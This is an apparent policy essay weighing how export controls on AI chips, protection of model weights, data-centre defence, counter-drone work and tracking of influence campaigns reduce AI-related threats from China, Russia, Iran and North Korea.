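Officials usually decide on specific measures, such as whether to license a shipment of chips, how to guard a data centre or how many interceptors to buy, rather than choosing between China and Russia in general. Each measure works much better against some states than others. Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research group, told The Cipher Brief that AI poses "a whole portfolio" of threats rather than a single one, including influence campaigns and hacking, the theft or distillation of American models, and the race to put AI to military use.

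The table gives rough judgements of how far each policy, if a government carried it out well, would reduce the danger from each state.

| Policy | China | Russia | Iran | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips | Large: they limit the training of frontier models | Small: drones and hackers need few advanced chips | Small: its attacks on AI use drones and missiles | Small: fraud and theft need little compute |
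| Protection of model weights | Large: China has the chips to exploit a theft | Moderate: it could run only a few copies | Small: weaker hackers and few chips | Moderate: skilled thieves but few chips |
| Limits on releasing open-weight models | Small: China makes most of the best ones | Small unless China joins in | Small unless China joins in | Small unless China joins in |
| Physical and air defence of data centres | Moderate: mainly in a war over Taiwan | Moderate: mainly in Europe | Large in the Gulf, small in America | Small: no known attacks |
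| Cyber defence of infrastructure | Large: its hackers keep long-term access | Large: its hackers already tamper with controls | Moderate: it has hit small utilities | Moderate: it mainly wants money |
| Counter-drone work | Moderate: useful around Taiwan | Large | Large | Small outside Korea |
| Tracking of influence campaigns | Moderate | Moderate: many campaigns, uncertain effect | Small | Small |

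The ranking matters least for cyber defence and most for chip controls, because chip controls do a lot against China but very little against the other three states.

### How the chip controls have changed

The US Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making tools to China on 7 October 2022. In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, officials accused China of using such chips to build weapons, speed up military decisions and abuse human rights. They mentioned China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, but not AGI or superintelligence, so someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away could still support the controls. The United States also wanted to stay ahead. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President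 Biden's national security adviser, had said the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in some technologies.

In October 2023 the Commerce Department extended the controls to Chinese companies' operations in other countries. The rule left unclear whether those companies could rent chips they could not buy. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the largest importers of advanced chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Biden's last attempt to control that trade was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, issued in January 2025. It required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models and set national chip quotas, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* estimated at roughly 50,000 high-end chips per country.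 The Trump administration dropped the framework four months later.

Trump then loosened the controls on China itself. Officials had normally refused licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) told them to judge each application separately. Exporters must show that the sales will not delay chips for American customers. For each type of chip, they may send China no more than half the number they ship to customers in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test samples first.

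Chinese companies asked for 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and Commerce approved 879,000, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Nearly a third of the approved chips were for companies that the Pentagon now lists as linked to China's military, which Chris McGuire, a former US official, called "astonishing". But Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that only Tencent was on the list when officials approved the sales. Even so, Tencent's 150,000 chips were 17 per cent of those approved, which is hard to reconcile with controls meant to hold back China's army.

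Few of the approved chips reached China. By May none had arrived, and The Cipher Brief reported that Beijing was quietly steering its companies towards Chinese chipmakers. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October. If each chip cost $25,000 to $30,000, that would be 80,000 to 96,000 chips, about a tenth of the number approved. Nvidia has since stopped the sales.

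A Commerce rule from November 2026 covers rented chips. It requires a licence to supply any overseas data centre that gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 760 Nvidia H100 chips, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. Companies also need licences to send advanced chips to Brazil and the four Southeast Asian importers. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the commerce secretary sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers there will pass chips on to others.

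Congress may go further. In early December its leaders agreed to add three bills to the annual defence package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to be trackable, and the Match Act would restrict more chip-making tools, including those that allied countries sell.

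### What the controls have done to China

After a classified briefing on the controls in April 2026, two Republican committee chairmen, Rick Crawford and Brian Mast, said that the controls had strengthened the American lead and that China was evading them through smuggling, distillation and remote access (House Intelligence Committee, *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China*, 2026). Their statement is weak evidence by itself, because Mast had sponsored a bill to tighten the controls and the public cannot see what the chairmen were shown.

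ChinaTalk estimates that China rents about a fifth of its AI compute abroad, and about a third of the compute it can use to train the most advanced models. That third equals roughly 1.2 million H100s, so China's total supply for frontier training is about 3.6 million. An H200 has about the same raw computing power as an H100, so the 879,000 chips that Commerce approved would have added about a quarter to that supply, and the 3.4 million that companies wanted would have nearly doubled it. The approved chips could have replaced almost three-quarters of the rented compute that Commerce moved to cut off in November.

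ChinaTalk estimates that the November rule could give the United States six more months of lead, but only if Commerce enforces it. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets as a sign of a split inside the government. A week after the rule came out, Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive under pressure from Trump. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Huang had resigned in a scandal involving a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. The rule is also legally vulnerable because Commerce used to advise cloud companies that selling computing power was not an export, and it had supported a bill to give it authority over such sales. A court could agree with the department's earlier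 advice.

### Do the controls restrict Russia?

The controls are now legally stricter for Russia than for China. In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia it needed licences to sell its A100 and H100 chips to both countries, according to the company filing quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China*. Russia, Iran and North Korea are in the same group of arms-embargoed countries as China, but the January 2026 relaxation did not cover them. The November rule also restricts data centres serving companies based in Russia or Iran, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*.

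The controls mainly stop Russia from training large models, which it was not close to doing. The limit of 760 chips suits a policy aimed at Chinese AI labs, but Russia's national target for 2030 is equivalent to only about 1,000 H100s for AI work. If the limit applied to Russian companies, this rule would let one foreign data centre offer them three-quarters of that without a licence, although other sanctions would forbid many such deals.

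An export policy aimed at Russia would concentrate on the resellers that supply its drone makers. Such a policy could also conflict with US negotiations with China. In November 2025 the United States suspended for one year a rule that extended its trade blacklists to subsidiaries of listed companies, and China eased its limits on rare-earth exports in return, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). The rule applied worldwide, so suspending it also helped subsidiaries of blacklisted Russian companies.

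### Limiting China's compute or spreading American technology

When the Commerce Department announced the November rule, it promised both to promote "the global adoption of American technology" and to protect sensitive technology, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. Trump said the same day that selling less advanced chips was "a good thing, not a bad thing".

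Supporters of wider sales argue that developers who learn to use American chips and software will keep buying them, and that the profits pay for the next generation of chips. They also argue that if American companies refuse to sell, Huawei will take their customers. The argument is convincing for a country such as Malaysia, which will buy from another supplier if it can't buy from American companies. The American Security Project says Middle Eastern countries already use digital infrastructure that Huawei, ZTE and Alibaba own and operate. The argument is much less convincing for China, because Beijing discouraged purchases of the H200 even after Washington had approved them. American companies cannot keep a market for long if its government is determined to replace them.

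Supporters of tight limits answer that advanced chips are unlike other exports because they determine how fast a country's AI research advances. Their case weakens over time, because controls give Chinese companies a reason to buy Huawei's chips, and those sales give Huawei money to improve them.

The disagreement depends largely on when powerful AI will arrive. Someone who expects superintelligence by 2030 should want to deny China compute now, even if that leads to better Chinese chips in 2035. If AI instead spreads slowly through the economy, as electricity did, it matters more whose chips the world uses in 2035. A person who puts Russia first has little at stake in this argument but might want to offer Beijing looser controls if it stopped the sale of drone parts to Russia, which China-first hawks would consider a terrible trade.

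### What it takes to protect model weights

Export controls would achieve much less if China could copy the best American models. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND defined five levels of security by the kind of attacker each should stop.

| Level | Attacker | Typical resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Skilled individual hackers | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
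| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | About 10 people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading spy agencies | About 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations | About 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

China and Russia could probably both mount an operation at the top level. To stop one, a company would need to keep its weights on isolated networks, give very few people access to them, and check its hardware and suppliers for tampering. RAND concluded that companies could not yet reach level 5 and would need help from national security agencies to do so.

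Limiting how fast data can leave a building is one of the most useful defences against the theft of model weights. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, a thief could copy them in about 13 minutes. If the company allowed only one megabyte a second to leave, the theft would take more than 11 days, and staff would have a much better chance of noticing. A company that sells access to its model cannot cut the connection completely, so a thief might hide pieces of the weights in the model's answers. The Foreign Affairs essay that QOSHE reposted describes a defence in which the company reruns a small sample of requests on a trusted, isolated system and investigates any answers that differ.

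In May 2025 Anthropic adopted more than 100 security controls, including limits on outgoing data, for its most capable model at the time. It said the controls should stop most attackers but did not claim they would stop state programmes that target the company specifically, so they are at about RAND's third level. Companies also depend on the security of their suppliers. That year researchers at the security company Wiz found a flaw in Nvidia's software that could have let attackers run malware on a server and steal weights. There is no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw before the researchers found it.

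The essay calls for binding minimum security controls on all frontier labs, like those governments require at nuclear sites. Strong security slows research, so a company that isolated its networks alone would lose ground to American rivals that had not, whereas a common rule would slow all of them. The rule would still reduce the American lead if Chinese labs kept the same pace, but that lead would be of little use if a rival could steal the labs' work.

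### Guarding data centres and the utilities they need

The American Security Project estimates that by 2030 the United States needs to spend $500 billion more on AI compute than current projections, partly to provide backup, and $2 billion more on cyber and physical defences. A single Patriot air-defence battery costs about $1 billion, so $2 billion could not buy air defence for many sites. It would buy much more protection if spent on guards, background checks and secure control systems in the United States, where an insider or a hacker is a more likely danger than a missile.

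Data centres in the Gulf are different because Iran can attack them, as it did Amazon's. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), which Google's charitable arm funded, warns that even expensive defences may fail against repeated swarms of cheap drones. It suggests deciding which computing work belongs in which country. Developers can train a model almost anywhere, but they serve users better from nearby. A sensible plan would be to train the most advanced models, and keep their weights, away from Iran's drones and to run ordinary services in the Gulf. This would also reduce the risk of theft by Chinese spies.

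The US government recognises 16 sectors of critical infrastructure, each with an agency responsible for its security, but data centres are not one of them. No American law defines what the government owes a privately owned American data centre abroad if someone attacks it.

Local utilities need protection from several states. The FBI identified about 200 American organisations that the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon had broken into. One was a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, where the hackers stayed for ten months. Iranian hackers got into a Pennsylvania water authority's control equipment. Changing default passwords and taking controllers off the public internet make such attacks harder, whichever country the hackers work for.

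### Open models, drones and propaganda

An American ban on releasing powerful open-weight models would do little on its own while Chinese ones remained available. Biden's framework of January 2025 avoided this problem by not restricting open models. An agreement with China to limit such releases could reduce the threat from every weaker state, but Beijing would have to give up a policy that has won its companies users around the world. The limits would also take useful tools away from researchers and from small organisations defending their own networks. They would make sense mainly for models that could help someone build a biological weapon, where preventing a single attack might outweigh these losses.

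Counter-drone work helps Ukraine now, would help protect Gulf data centres if Iran attacked again, and could protect American bases in the Pacific. A China-first planner can therefore support much of what a Russia-first planner wants. They would disagree about where to send the equipment and which drones to prepare for, since a cheap, short-range interceptor is more useful in Ukraine than over the Pacific.

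Tracking influence campaigns is inexpensive and works against all four states, because investigators look for networks of fake accounts regardless of who runs them. Its value depends on how much the campaigns change people's minds, which nobody has measured well. Europe takes the problem more seriously than the United States does. In 2015 the European Union set up a team to expose Russian disinformation, while the Trump administration has closed a State Department office that did similar work.

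### Building faster or defending now

Securing model weights, vetting employees, fixing utilities' controllers and catching smugglers are mostly dull measures, but they make sense whichever state is ranked first. Choosing between developing better AI quickly and defending against current weapons is harder.

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, signed a strategy that called moving too slowly a greater risk than moving imperfectly. But The Cipher Brief argues that armed forces take years to absorb new AI, so a lead of a few months in the best model matters little on the battlefield. The US Army is trying to develop AI that still works when an enemy cuts its communications. That would be useful against both Russia and China, and would probably help the army more than a slightly better model that it could reach only through the cloud. Aschenbrenner would answer that superintelligence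 could make all such equipment obsolete. Anyone who gives his forecast a serious chance should put some money into better models and some into AI that works without communications.

The two aims compete more for electricity and skilled engineers than for money, because private investors pay for most frontier models. Interceptors are even scarcer. The United States made only about 600 of its most advanced Patriot interceptors in 2025, and Ukraine, the Gulf states and American forces in Asia all want them.

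European governments have different reasons to hurry, because Russia is close and few of their companies are near the AI frontier. Air defence, drones and secure networks matter more to them than another month of American lead in AI. Washington wants European help against China. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, expects about a fifth of this year's revenue to come from China. The Match Act would direct American officials to negotiate with allies over such sales and then to impose controls on foreign companies. ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines it has already sold.

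The Dutch could therefore lose income because of an American policy against China while their own intelligence services call Russia the greatest threat. The Dutch government may still agree that China should not get better chip-making tools, but it has a strong claim to something in return, such as American interceptors for Ukraine or help in stopping the resellers that supply Russia's drone factories.
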